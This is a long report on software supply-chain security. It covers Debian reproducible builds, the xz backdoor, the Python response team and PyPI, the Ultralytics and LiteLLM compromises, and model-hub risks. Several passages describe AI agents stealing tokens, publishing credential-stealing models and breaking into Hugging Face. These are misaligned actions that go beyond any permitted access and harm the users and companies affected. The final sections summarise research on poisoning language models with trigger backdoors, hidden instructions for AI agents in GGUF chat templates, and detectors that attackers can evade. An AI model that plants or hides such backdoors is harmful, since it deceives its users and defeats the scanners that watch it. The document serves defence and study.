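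On 10 May 2026 Debian's release team announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". According to *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026), the team's software had begun to block new packages from testing if they could not be reproduced, and existing packages if they had become irreproducible. Packages that were already irreproducible can stay for now. Holger Levsen, who has worked on reproducible builds since 2014, had presented the reproducibility figures at a conference on 9 May (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*).

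| Branch | Packages | Reproduced | Source packages failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forky, the next stable release | For ordinary 64-bit PCs | 97.2% | 512 |
| Forky | Independent of processor type | 98.3% | 419 |
| Forky | For 64-bit ARM processors | 97.7% | 408 |
| Trixie, the current stable release | For ordinary 64-bit PCs | 95.6% | 803 |
| Trixie | Independent of processor type | 91.7% | 2,001 |
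| Trixie security updates | For ordinary 64-bit PCs | 82.7% | 15 |

Debian records the exact environment of each official build, and Levsen's service recreates it. An older service varies the conditions to expose hidden problems. In June, the Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates this work, found that 95.4% of forky's packages for 64-bit PCs were reproducible under that stricter test. Gevers considers Levsen's easier test the one that matters, because it covers the files people install. The low figure for security updates comes from only a few packages, but users are under pressure to install those quickly.

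Some of the failures matter more than the percentages suggest. The release team's public log of exceptions shows that, as of late November 2026, the Linux kernel had been exempt since June. The log also contains dozens of waivers for particular versions, including several of GCC, which compiles much of Debian's source code. One known obstacle for the kernel is the key that signs its modules. Builds differ if each one creates a new key, but if the key is fixed, outsiders need it to repeat the build (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

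Ordinary users get little direct protection so far, since their machines don't check the rebuild results before installing a package. In June the project published a demonstration that installs a package only if two independent rebuilders confirm it and all its dependencies. On Levsen's example computer, nobody could reproduce 60 of the 2,268 packages, so a strict rule would probably block many installations. Levsen also asked people to set up more rebuilders, because Debian had only five or six and users shouldn't have to trust his.

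Reproducible builds wouldn't have exposed the xz backdoor, because everyone would have built the same malicious program from the same malicious archive. Levsen acknowledges that insecure software stays insecure when it builds reproducibly. Jia Tan also used reproducible builds as cover. Their second patch, in 2021, fixed an apparent reproducibility problem, and they gave reproducibility as the reason for replacing the test files in 2024.

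### Help for maintainers

Support for maintainers has changed less visibly than Debian's tools. Collin opened a donation account in January 2025 but can't accept money from people in Finland because of Finnish law on fundraising. The distributors' list gained sponsorship from the Open Source Security Foundation, but Reproducible Builds moved the Open Technology Fund, an American funder, to its list of former sponsors in June 2026 (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

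Funding can give a maintainer more time, but xz also needed a second person whom Collin could trust, and Jia Tan took that role. A reader commenting on Corbet's article suggested that distributions reject poorly maintained software using an automated score based partly on the number of reviewers. The same reader expected this to block thousands of packages and noted that a determined attacker could impersonate several maintainers. Another reader compared the problem to infiltration of intelligence agencies, which accept that they will sometimes trust the wrong person and try to limit the damage. A third replied that this approach requires a lot of deliberate inefficiency and enough staff to sustain it.

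### Whether openness worked

Some people thought the discovery showed the strength of open development, because outsiders had caught a sophisticated attack, probably before anyone used it. Others thought only luck had prevented a disaster. Corbet accepted both views. Freund started looking by chance, but he could find the cause because he was free to take apart every program involved and belonged to a community that keeps good tools for doing so.

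His argument is convincing for the investigation. Freund, who stressed that he wasn't a security researcher, traced a half-second delay through OpenSSH and liblzma to the build script and the test files. Florian Weimer then extracted the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script that checked whether a machine was likely to be affected. If the product had been closed, Freund could have complained to the vendor about slow logins, but he would have found it much harder to prove the cause.

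Openness did much less to prevent the attack. Both halves of the backdoor were public for 33 days before Freund reported it, and no reviewer had connected them. Anyone could have read the release archive, but hardly anyone had a reason to. Open development also helped Jia Tan, because Collin could give a stranger control of xz without learning who they were.

It is harder to judge how close the attack came to succeeding. The change to systemd would probably have closed the route to OpenSSH in later releases. But Fedora 40 was in beta and due in April. On 28 March, the day Freund alerted the distributors, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 shortly before its spring release. With a faster backdoor, the attacker might have had access for months or years to servers running those systems. Corbet thought it likely that the same people had tried other routes under other names. We can't tell from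 one detected attack how many others went unnoticed. The half-second delay that exposed this one was a mistake a more careful attacker could avoid.

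## Python's security response team and package index

When the xz backdoor was discovered, Debian's developers could withdraw the package because they decide what their distribution contains. By contrast, anyone can publish on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the site from which Python users download extra packages, so its staff usually learn of a malicious package only after people can install it. A separate group, the Python Security Response Team, privately handles flaws in the language and in pip, the program that installs packages.

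### The response team's old mailing list

Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, called for the security response team's first members in February 2005. Someone who had found a flaw had asked on a public forum how to report it and got only unhelpful referrals. They then wrote to the affected module's authors, and somebody forwarded the report. In *Wanted* (2005), van Rossum recalled that he "happened to have time to deal with it". Reports could still go unanswered after the team was set up. In *Python security team* (2008), Victor Stinner, who is now a member, asked whether a security team existed because he had emailed about a flaw and heard nothing.

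By 2025 the team consisted of about 30 subscribers to a private mailing list. Its official description was a "highly trusted cabal of Python developers". Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, wrote new rules for the team. According to *PEP 811* (Larson, 2025), the team had no procedure for admitting or removing anyone. Reports arrived as email threads with no one assigned to them, so members couldn't tell whether a colleague was already dealing with one. They prepared fixes in a single private copy of Python's code, and anyone they invited to help with one flaw could see all the others. This discouraged them from inviting the developers who knew the affected code best.

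Larson faced much the same trade-off as the people who run linux-distros. Each extra person who knows about an unfixed flaw adds risk, but the team often needs outside experts, and so few people were joining that it might eventually struggle to handle reports. He responded by controlling access to each report separately. The team can see every report, and its members can invite another developer, or the person who found the flaw, to work on a single report without seeing the others.

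### Joining the team and handling a report

New membership rules for Python's security response team have applied since December 2025. An existing member nominates a candidate, and the members vote for a week. The candidate joins with two thirds of the votes unless the Steering Council, Python's elected leadership, vetoes the choice. The council can also remove members by a simple vote.

Larson's first draft let the council alone decide whom to admit, and only from among core team members, triagers (volunteers who sort bug reports) and Foundation staff. In the forum thread *PEP 811*, one participant saw no need for a fixed list of eligible people if the council had to approve each one anyway, and another proposed the members' vote. Larson accepted both points. He now describes a good candidate as anyone with security expertise whom the Python community knows and trusts (Larson, in *Join the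 Python Security Response Team!*). Jacob Coffee, a Foundation engineer, became the first new member since 2023 who wasn't a release manager.

The rules also remove people who stop taking part. Larson expected this to cut the team to about 15 at first. By November 2026 the public list in the Python Developer's Guide's *Python Security Response Team (PSRT)* had 25 names. Six were release managers, who prepare new versions of Python and can stay on the team even if they are inactive. Larson had proposed checking activity once a year and rejected more frequent checks because the team received so few reports that members might not get a chance to show they were active. The guide now sets the inactivity limit at six months.

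A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter files it privately on GitHub, the site that hosts Python's code. An administrator redirects people who send it by email.
2. A member volunteers as coordinator. If nobody has done so after three idle days, a bot picks someone who isn't a release manager or on the Steering Council.
3. The coordinator decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or nothing, inviting experts if necessary. Ordinary bugs go to the public tracker.
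4. For a vulnerability, the bot reserves a CVE number and creates a private copy of the code, where the coordinator and the experts write and review a fix.
5. The coordinator publishes the fix as a normal public change. Once it is in Python's development branch, the coordinator sends out an advisory and the work of adding the fix to older versions begins.

Coordinators have 90 days to finish, far longer than the 14 days on the linux-distros list or the kernel team's usual seven. But the 90 days include the time to write the fix, while the kernel team's seven days start once a fix is ready. Larson pointed out that many organisations reporting flaws publish after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, so a slower team would lose control of the date anyway. The limit does not address the problem that led to the kernel's rule change five months later, when different people were using AI to find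 the same flaw within days.

In the final step, the advisory comes out before most users can install a repaired version, because they run the older branches. Release managers learn about flaws in advance so that they can have a release ready, which should shorten the wait. When Larson wrote the rules, GitHub couldn't run Python's automated tests on a private copy, so a fix would get its full testing only in public. Kernel developers publish fixes early for much the same reason.

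Members are not allowed to tell their colleagues about a flaw or quietly install the fix on their employer's machines. Larson also discourages people from joining to get early warnings, the main reason people join linux-distros. The team's workload has been small compared with the kernel's. It published 16 advisories in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

### Objections to the new rules

In *Pre-PEP*, the discussion of Larson's first draft, a long-standing member worried that the team would lose quiet experts. He often said nothing for more than a year, but he read every report in case he could help. People knew he understood floating-point arithmetic and might invite him to work on a flaw there. They were less likely to know that he was also an expert on regular expressions, which describe text patterns and which an attacker can exploit to freeze a program. He would also probably miss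 an invitation, because he deleted most of his email unread and gave priority to the team's list.

Larson replied that commenting on one report a year was enough to stay, and that anyone removed could come back. He was more concerned that someone might take over a dormant account and read the embargoed reports. Debian's account managers have the same problem with unused keys, and its developers have discussed a timetable for dealing with them but haven't adopted one. The downside of Python's stricter rule is hard to measure, because nobody will notice that a removed expert's comment is missing.

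Another participant objected to relying on GitHub. The old mailing list ran on the Foundation's own infrastructure, whereas a company now stores the list of Python's unfixed flaws on servers its developers can't inspect. Larson had found no other free tool that connected as well with the platforms the developers already used. Others argued that the project could amend the rules if it ever left GitHub, and that the mailing list would remain for people who couldn't use the site. These answers are practical but don't remove the risk, because GitHub, which developers already trusted with Python's public code, now also holds secret information about its unfixed flaws.

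The discussion also covered the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, under which Foundation staff on the team would have to tell European authorities about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. One participant mentioned an interpretation under which the Foundation couldn't take on this role because it can't overrule the Steering Council. The participant considered this interpretation extreme, since it would exclude the foundations behind most community projects.

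### Checking who publishes a package

PyPI's staff can't review what people upload. Users created 130,000 new projects in 2025, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, and one full-time employee, Mike Fiedler, works on safety with help from volunteers and outside researchers. The staff therefore concentrate on making it harder to publish under someone else's name.

Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required publishers to use two-factor authentication, a password plus a second proof such as a code from a phone. In March 2024, several users complained that someone had turned it on for their accounts without their knowledge. PyPI's staff found no altered packages (PyPI, 2024), but they froze the accounts and made everyone who hadn't enrolled confirm their email address again. A fake login page can also trick someone into typing a code, so PyPI's staff recommend hardware keys, which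 respond only to the real site.

Many projects publish through an automated build service, which can't enter a code from a phone. Their developers used to give the service an API token, a long secret that works like a password until somebody cancels it. Anyone who stole the token could publish as the project. PyPI's staff have encouraged an alternative since 2023, called trusted publishing:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository, and which automated workflow in it, may publish the package.
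2. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. PyPI's servers check the signature and compare the statement with what the maintainer registered.
4. If they match, the servers issue a token that expires within minutes, and the workflow uses it to upload the files.

Nobody has to store a permanent secret, so there is less to steal. Maintainers can also set the workflow to wait for a person to approve the release. GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState support the system, and more than 50,000 projects use it.

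Since late 2024 the workflow has also been able to publish a provenance attestation, a signed statement that links a file's fingerprint to the repository and workflow that produced the file. PyPI verifies the attestation and publishes it alongside the package, and a copy goes into a public log. Unlike a Debian signature, which identifies the person who approved a package, an attestation identifies the build that produced it, and neither is evidence that the code is safe.

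These measures also don't protect users from a malicious publisher. In November 2024, PyPI's staff found that the maintainer of the aiocpa package was hiding code that sent users' credentials to a Telegram bot, and they removed the whole project.

### Quarantine

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators stopped malicious packages mainly by deleting them. They could rarely undo a deletion, so they had to be sure the package was malicious. They often had to decide at night or on weekends, from a phone.

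PyPI's administrators began quarantining projects in August 2024, and PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes the process. When an administrator quarantines a project, PyPI stops listing its files to installers and the owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. By the end of the year they had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one, whose owner had broken the rules by obfuscating its code and then fixed this.

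People can act on weaker evidence when they can undo a decision, and the response team applies this principle to the certificates that sign Python's installers. If someone reports that attackers have stolen a certificate, members can change the related passwords at once, but they verify the report before revoking the certificate because revoking it would disrupt users. Some past reports included signatures that turned out to be invalid.

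Quarantine covers the entire project, including its safe versions. PyPI's staff considered quarantining individual releases, but that would have been more complicated, and malware usually arrived in new projects with nothing worth saving. They knew that an attacker might add a malicious release to an established package, but decided to deal with that later.

The staff also wanted projects to be quarantined automatically while they were asleep. Since March 2024 any logged-in user has been able to report malware with a button on the project's page (PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024)). One idea was to quarantine a project after reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. An ordinary user's report would never be enough alone, because that would let people take down a rival's package.

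### Ultralytics, December 2024

The developers of Ultralytics, a popular AI library for analysing images, were using trusted publishing and attestations when an attacker got into their build system. The researcher Adnan Khan had reported the weakness in August, and the developers had fixed it the same day but accidentally reintroduced it ten days later.

On 4 December the attacker proposed two changes from branches whose names contained commands. An automated workflow inserted the names into a command line, which ran the commands. The attacker could then steal credentials and plant altered files in the cache, a store of files that the build system reuses. The build for the project's next release added a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives the times of all four malicious versions.

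| Version | Published (UTC) | Removed (UTC) | Available for | Published through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 5 December, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | The project's own workflow |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 5 December, 13:47 | 1 h | The project's own workflow |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 7 December, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | An old API token |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 December, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | An old API token |

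The first public complaint went to Google at 23:46 on 4 December, less than three hours after 8.3.41 was published. Google's Colab service, which runs Python on the company's computers, had blocked a user for cryptomining. At 05:34 the next morning, someone told the Ultralytics developers that the package on PyPI didn't match the code in their repository. Version 8.3.41 was removed almost four hours later. The developers then published 8.3.42 as a fix, but it was also infected, as Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* explains.

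That afternoon they announced they had banned the attacker's account. A day and a half later, the attacker published two more versions directly, using a token probably left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Khan warned the public at 04:00 on 7 December, and the packages stayed up for another six hours.

The first two versions had valid attestations, which showed investigators that the project's own workflow had built them. The attacker must therefore have altered either the source code or the build, and this led investigators to the cache. The last two versions had no attestations, and there was no activity in the repository at the time, which pointed to a stolen token (PyPI, *Supply-chain attack analysis*, 2024).

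Glenn Jocher of Ultralytics said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff, an engineer who analysed the attack, replied that nobody had bypassed anything, because the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had correctly verified them (Socket).

Woodruff was right, but his correction shows the limits of attestations. An installer that checked them would have accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. It could have rejected the two later versions for lacking attestations only if it had a record that Ultralytics normally published them, since many projects don't. The old token still worked because adopting trusted publishing doesn't cancel a project's existing tokens, so someone has to remember to cancel them. After the attack, PyPI's staff planned to identify tokens that had gone unused while a project published through trusted publishing.

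### LiteLLM, March 2026

The LiteLLM library lets programs use more than a hundred AI models through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week, and machines that run it often hold the keys to a company's accounts with several AI providers.

The attack started with Trivy, the security scanner whose compromised images Docker removed from its site on 23 March. According to Integrity360, an AI bot called hackerbot-claw stole a token from Trivy's developers in late February by exploiting an automated workflow. LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy by a label that could be moved to a different version, so when the attackers replaced the scanner, the build system ran their copy and exposed the token LiteLLM's developers used to publish on PyPI.

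The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions collected credentials from the user's machine and sent them to the attackers. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, an AI research company, became suspicious and used Claude to check. Claude confirmed that a fresh download contained the malicious code and suggested whom to contact at PyPI (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*).

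Telling LiteLLM's developers about the attack wasn't enough. By 13:03, someone using the project owner's account had closed the public report as "not planned", and hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion (FutureSearch, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, 2026). Freund had avoided this problem with xz by not reporting the backdoor to the project itself. McMahon could go to PyPI's staff, who could stop the downloads and didn't depend on the compromised account.

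PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) compares this attack with another on the package telnyx, which attackers compromised soon afterwards.

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

The two bad versions of LiteLLM received more than 119,000 downloads, about 780 a minute. The whole package usually gets around 1,700 a minute, so PyPI's staff estimated that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The download count overstates the number of victims, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

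Other people's figures are lower. LiteLLM's developers wrote that the packages were live for about 40 minutes (LiteLLM, 2026). *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Neither period fits PyPI's records, because if the first report came 79 minutes after the upload, the packages would have been gone before anyone reported them. Hnyk also found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that relied on LiteLLM allowed the compromised versions, which doesn't depend on the timing.

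PyPI's staff acted much faster on LiteLLM than anyone had in the Ultralytics attack, where the first bad version was available for over 12 hours. They received 13 reports through the malware button and could hide LiteLLM before they had finished investigating. Reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine of telnyx automatically, but both the first report and the quarantine after it took longer than for LiteLLM. The automatic system has to wait for enough credible reports, and LiteLLM probably had more users to notice a problem.

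The quarantine also had the side effect that PyPI's staff had foreseen in 2024. It covered every version of LiteLLM, as *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reported that day. Even companies that had carefully chosen an older, safe version couldn't install it from PyPI until the staff lifted the quarantine, which they had done by 20:15. The malware was being downloaded about 780 times a minute, so the quarantine was clearly justified. But the staff had put off handling this rare case, and it had now affected one of the most popular packages on the site.

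### Changes after March

PyPI's staff and volunteers closed 66% of malware reports within four hours in 2025, which would be good for an obscure package but too slow for LiteLLM. After the attack, the staff therefore advised users to set a "cooldown", which makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days, such as the last three. A one-day cooldown would have avoided every malicious version of Ultralytics, LiteLLM and telnyx, since each was gone within 13 hours.

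Cooldowns delay urgent security fixes, although some update tools exempt those. They also work only if someone finds the malware during the wait. Researchers' scanners may find it, but users noticed the Ultralytics attack because their computers slowed down. The xz backdoor was public for 33 days before Freund reported it, so a three-day cooldown would have made no difference.

The staff also closed a gap that no attacker was known to have used. Publishers could add files to old releases, so someone with a stolen token could have put malware into a version that users had trusted for years. Since July 2026, PyPI's servers have rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old. People had discussed this since January 2024, but some projects relied on adding files to old releases to support new versions of Python. The staff checked 15,000 popular packages and found only 56 that had added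 files for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. They then took the proposal to a meeting of packaging developers, who found it acceptable (PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026)).

One participant in the thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* argued that the staff could withdraw the rule later but couldn't undo an attack. A developer complained that the rule broke his nightly tests on PyPI's practice site.

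### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM's developers adopted trusted publishing and rebuilt their release system with isolated environments and stricter checks (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). LiteLLM acknowledged that on 21 October the new system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

The LiteLLM compromise began in May, when someone committed a master key to a public repository. This led to the theft of three GitHub tokens, according to Jensen and Wang (2026), *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. The attackers used stolen tokens to both submit and approve the malicious packages (Arghire (2026), *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). They also pointed the official release system at a lookalike repository (Neely (2026), *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*).

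The attackers stole a permanent PyPI token in March. Trusted publishing had removed that token by the time they returned in October, so they stole access to the system that was allowed to publish. Requiring approval is a good safeguard against one stolen account, but it fails when an attacker controls both the account that submits a release and an account that can approve it.

The infected LiteLLM package was available for 1 hour 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Infected container images stayed up until 14:20 (Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). Ten days later, nobody had established how many people had installed the package. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

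LiteLLM's developers have since stopped storing a permanent key for signing releases. They have also opened a private registry where selected organisations can get fixes for the most severe flaws before they are made public. They argue that AI agents can turn a public patch into an attack before users have time to upgrade (LiteLLM). Python's response team does not give selected users this early access. Anyone with access to the registry can study a fix to find the flaw, so the registry's safety depends on who has access and how long the fixes stay private.

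## Poisoned checkpoints and how model hubs respond

PyPI's staff could hide LiteLLM within hours partly because people could read the malicious code and see what it did. The staff of a model hub can't always rely on that. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and an attacker can make one harmful in two ways. They can put malicious code in the model's files, which the user's computer then runs. Or they can train the model to misbehave only in circumstances they choose, such as when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

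Microsoft (2026) made the same distinction when it announced a backdoor scanner in February. Its researchers described code tampering as ordinary malware, which existing tools can look for. They consider a poisoned model harder to detect because it behaves normally under almost all conditions.

### Malicious code in model files

To share a model, developers must first save its billions of numbers to disk, and for years many used pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file is a set of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and those instructions can also run other code. Opening a stranger's model could therefore give the stranger control of the computer. In its documentation, Hugging Face cites this risk as the reason it built picklescan, which searches pickle files for dangerous instructions, and has outside firms scan public repositories.

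Safetensors, a newer format that Hugging Face developed, removes the problem for the weights. The file contains only numbers and a short index, and the loader rejects a file with anything extra. But a model folder can also contain loading code. Many people also use GGUF, a single-file format for running compressed models on their own computers. Opening a GGUF file doesn't normally run code from it, but the file contains the chat template, a short script in which an attacker can hide instructions that the user never sees.

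In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Five GGUF models, from two accounts, were malicious. Two contained a Windows program that steals passwords and spies on the user, and three had hidden instructions meant for AI agents. Together they had 2,428 downloads. The headline overstates the number of victims because, as Düzgün concedes, Hugging Face counts downloads and not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick. Both campaigns required a person or an agent to run a command after loading the model.

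Between August 2023 and January 2024, the security firm Protect AI found 3,354 models with malicious code, according to Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024). Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them, or 40%, as unsafe. Protect AI later became one of Hugging Face's scanning partners. By 1 April 2025 it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*.

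That is roughly one repository in 27, but most of those models are probably harmless. A scanner that flags anything that could be dangerous will also flag models that developers saved in an old format. Düzgün's five are attacks that someone examined individually, in one file format and by one method. We can't tell from either figure how many malicious models the site contains.

Scanners also miss malicious models. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two that passed every check, one apparently because picklescan didn't recognise the file as a pickle. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which excludes many models. On 24 November 2026 the security firm JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models that stole credentials. One contained no weights and still drew no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then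 Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

PyPI's staff also deal with failures of this kind, and better scanners can reduce them. Someone who suspects a file can take it apart to find out whether it is malicious.

### Harmful behaviour in the weights

A file scanner can't find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the file contains only numbers, as it should. Jia Tan had to hide the xz backdoor in two test files that reviewers couldn't read, but nearly everything in a model release is unreadable.

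An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model without access to the developer's computers, by publishing pages on the public web that developers may use as training data. Until recently, many researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

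A hundred poisoned documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers further trained a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. This held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

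These experiments don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial model. Developers put a raw model through a lot of further training to turn it into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor would survive that. They did find that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Gibberish is also simple to teach, and subtler behaviour might need more examples. Still, given this result, developers can't assume that attacks get harder as models get bigger.

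Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German. They then trained the original model on 5,000 of these lists, all written for a user with a particular name, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt included that name, and never otherwise.

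The researchers suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists can't tell that the name matters, because it has no ordinary examples to compare them with. The effect also appeared, more weakly, with harmful behaviour. Misaligned answers under the trigger prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the training data included clean examples, while answers under a normal prompt stayed about as safe as before.

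Someone who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore conclude that it is harmless. More generally, training data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned. Model hub staff are in a worse position than the developer because they usually see only the finished weights.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Testing a model's answers won't reveal a backdoor unless a tester happens to type the trigger. In 2026 researchers published several ways around this.

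Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor. When given an almost empty prompt, these models often reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tries the fragments as triggers and checks for unusual patterns inside the model. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of what the backdoor does. According to AI News (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models.

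Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about once in 18 tries. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor.

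Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried a method closer to how a maintainer reviews a patch. A script compares the original model's weights with those of a fine-tuned version and writes a one-page summary of the words most affected by the change. A language model then reads the summary and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. In the experiment, the backdoor made the fine-tuned model write code that contacted the wrong server.

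The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions (85%) and described the change correctly each time. It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean versions (2.2%). When the description said that the new server was intended, it flagged only one of the 47, so it was judging the change against its stated purpose. This partly solves the problem that nobody can read a list of changed weights.

The method has serious limits, most of which Bulut tested:

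- It found none of 48 backdoors in adapters, small add-on files that many people publish in place of a full model.
- It never found a backdoor that changed a single character of the server's name.
- A cheap comparison of the two models' outputs, with no trigger in the prompts, did better. With that information the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 full versions and 41 of the 48 adapters.
- The main experiment used one tiny model with 270 million parameters, and no attacker tried to evade the method.

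*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a detection method against an attacker who knows how it works. The method compares a suspect model's weights with the original model's, and it correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed on all 16 models built to evade it in one way and all eight built to evade it in another. The second kind of evasion did not make the backdoors less effective.

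| Method | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | The model's files |
| Bulut, from the weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | Also the original model, some clean fine-tuned versions and a description of the intended change |
| Khilar, from the weights | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Also the original model and some clean fine-tuned versions |

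The scores come from different models and backdoors, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They are also weak evidence about large models. Khilar quotes TrojAI, an American research programme on backdoors, as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". In one study Khilar cites, a detector for poisoned adapters had a perfect score on models with 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some simple kinds of network, someone who builds the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no practical examination will find.

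A false-alarm rate of 2.2% across a hub's 3.27 million repositories would produce about 72,000 false alarms. Nobody could run Bulut's method on all of them anyway, because most come without the comparison models it needs. But any weight scanner used on a whole hub will produce many false alarms, even at a low rate. For now these tools suit a company that wants to check one model before using it, but they can't screen a hub's weights the way picklescan screens its files.

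### What Hugging Face's staff do with a suspect model

Hugging Face's mildest response is to label models, showing Protect AI's findings on each model's page so users can read them before downloading. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an older article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Hugging Face usually flagged suspect models without removing them, and people downloaded them at their own risk.

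A repository can also be gated, so users must accept conditions before they can reach the files. Staff can also disable a repository or take it down. They disabled all 13 repositories in JFrog's case on the day it was found. Düzgün listed the five GGUF models as still online on 27 November, and Hugging Face had disabled them too by 29 November.

Staff at model hubs act quickly when a model contains malware, but they are less consistent about models that work as advertised and are meant for attacks. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or write malicious code. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that was named as a tool for offensive hacking. It left up another version by the same person, also with its safeguards removed, but with restricted access. Other people's models marketed for attacks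 stayed up with no access restrictions. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports asking the company why it had removed one model and not the others, and getting no reply.

A poisoned checkpoint would probably fall between these cases. Its publisher would deny the problem or might not know about it, and the evidence would be a scanner's score or a few strange answers. PyPI's administrators could at least read a hidden package's code before deciding whether to restore it.

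### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, the same week it detected the attack. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models were involved.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected and would contact them directly. It advised everyone to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. According to Fortune (2026), a fuller 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, followed later that month.

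Anyone who had downloaded a model needed to know whether the intruder had changed it. In the first announcement, Hugging Face's staff wrote that the software they distribute themselves was "verified clean". For the public models and datasets, they wrote only that they had found "no evidence of tampering", and they didn't explain how they had looked.

That is a reasonable thing to say four or five days into an investigation that covers millions of repositories, but users had to take the company's word for it. The company probably has a hash of every stored file (a short code that changes if any part of the file does), but those records help only if the intruder couldn't alter them too. One commenter on the announcement asked whether there was a feed for future incidents. Linux administrators have had oss-security for this for many years.

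### What a signature proves

Signatures would let users check for themselves. Kernel developers came to rely on them more after the 2011 break-in on their own servers.

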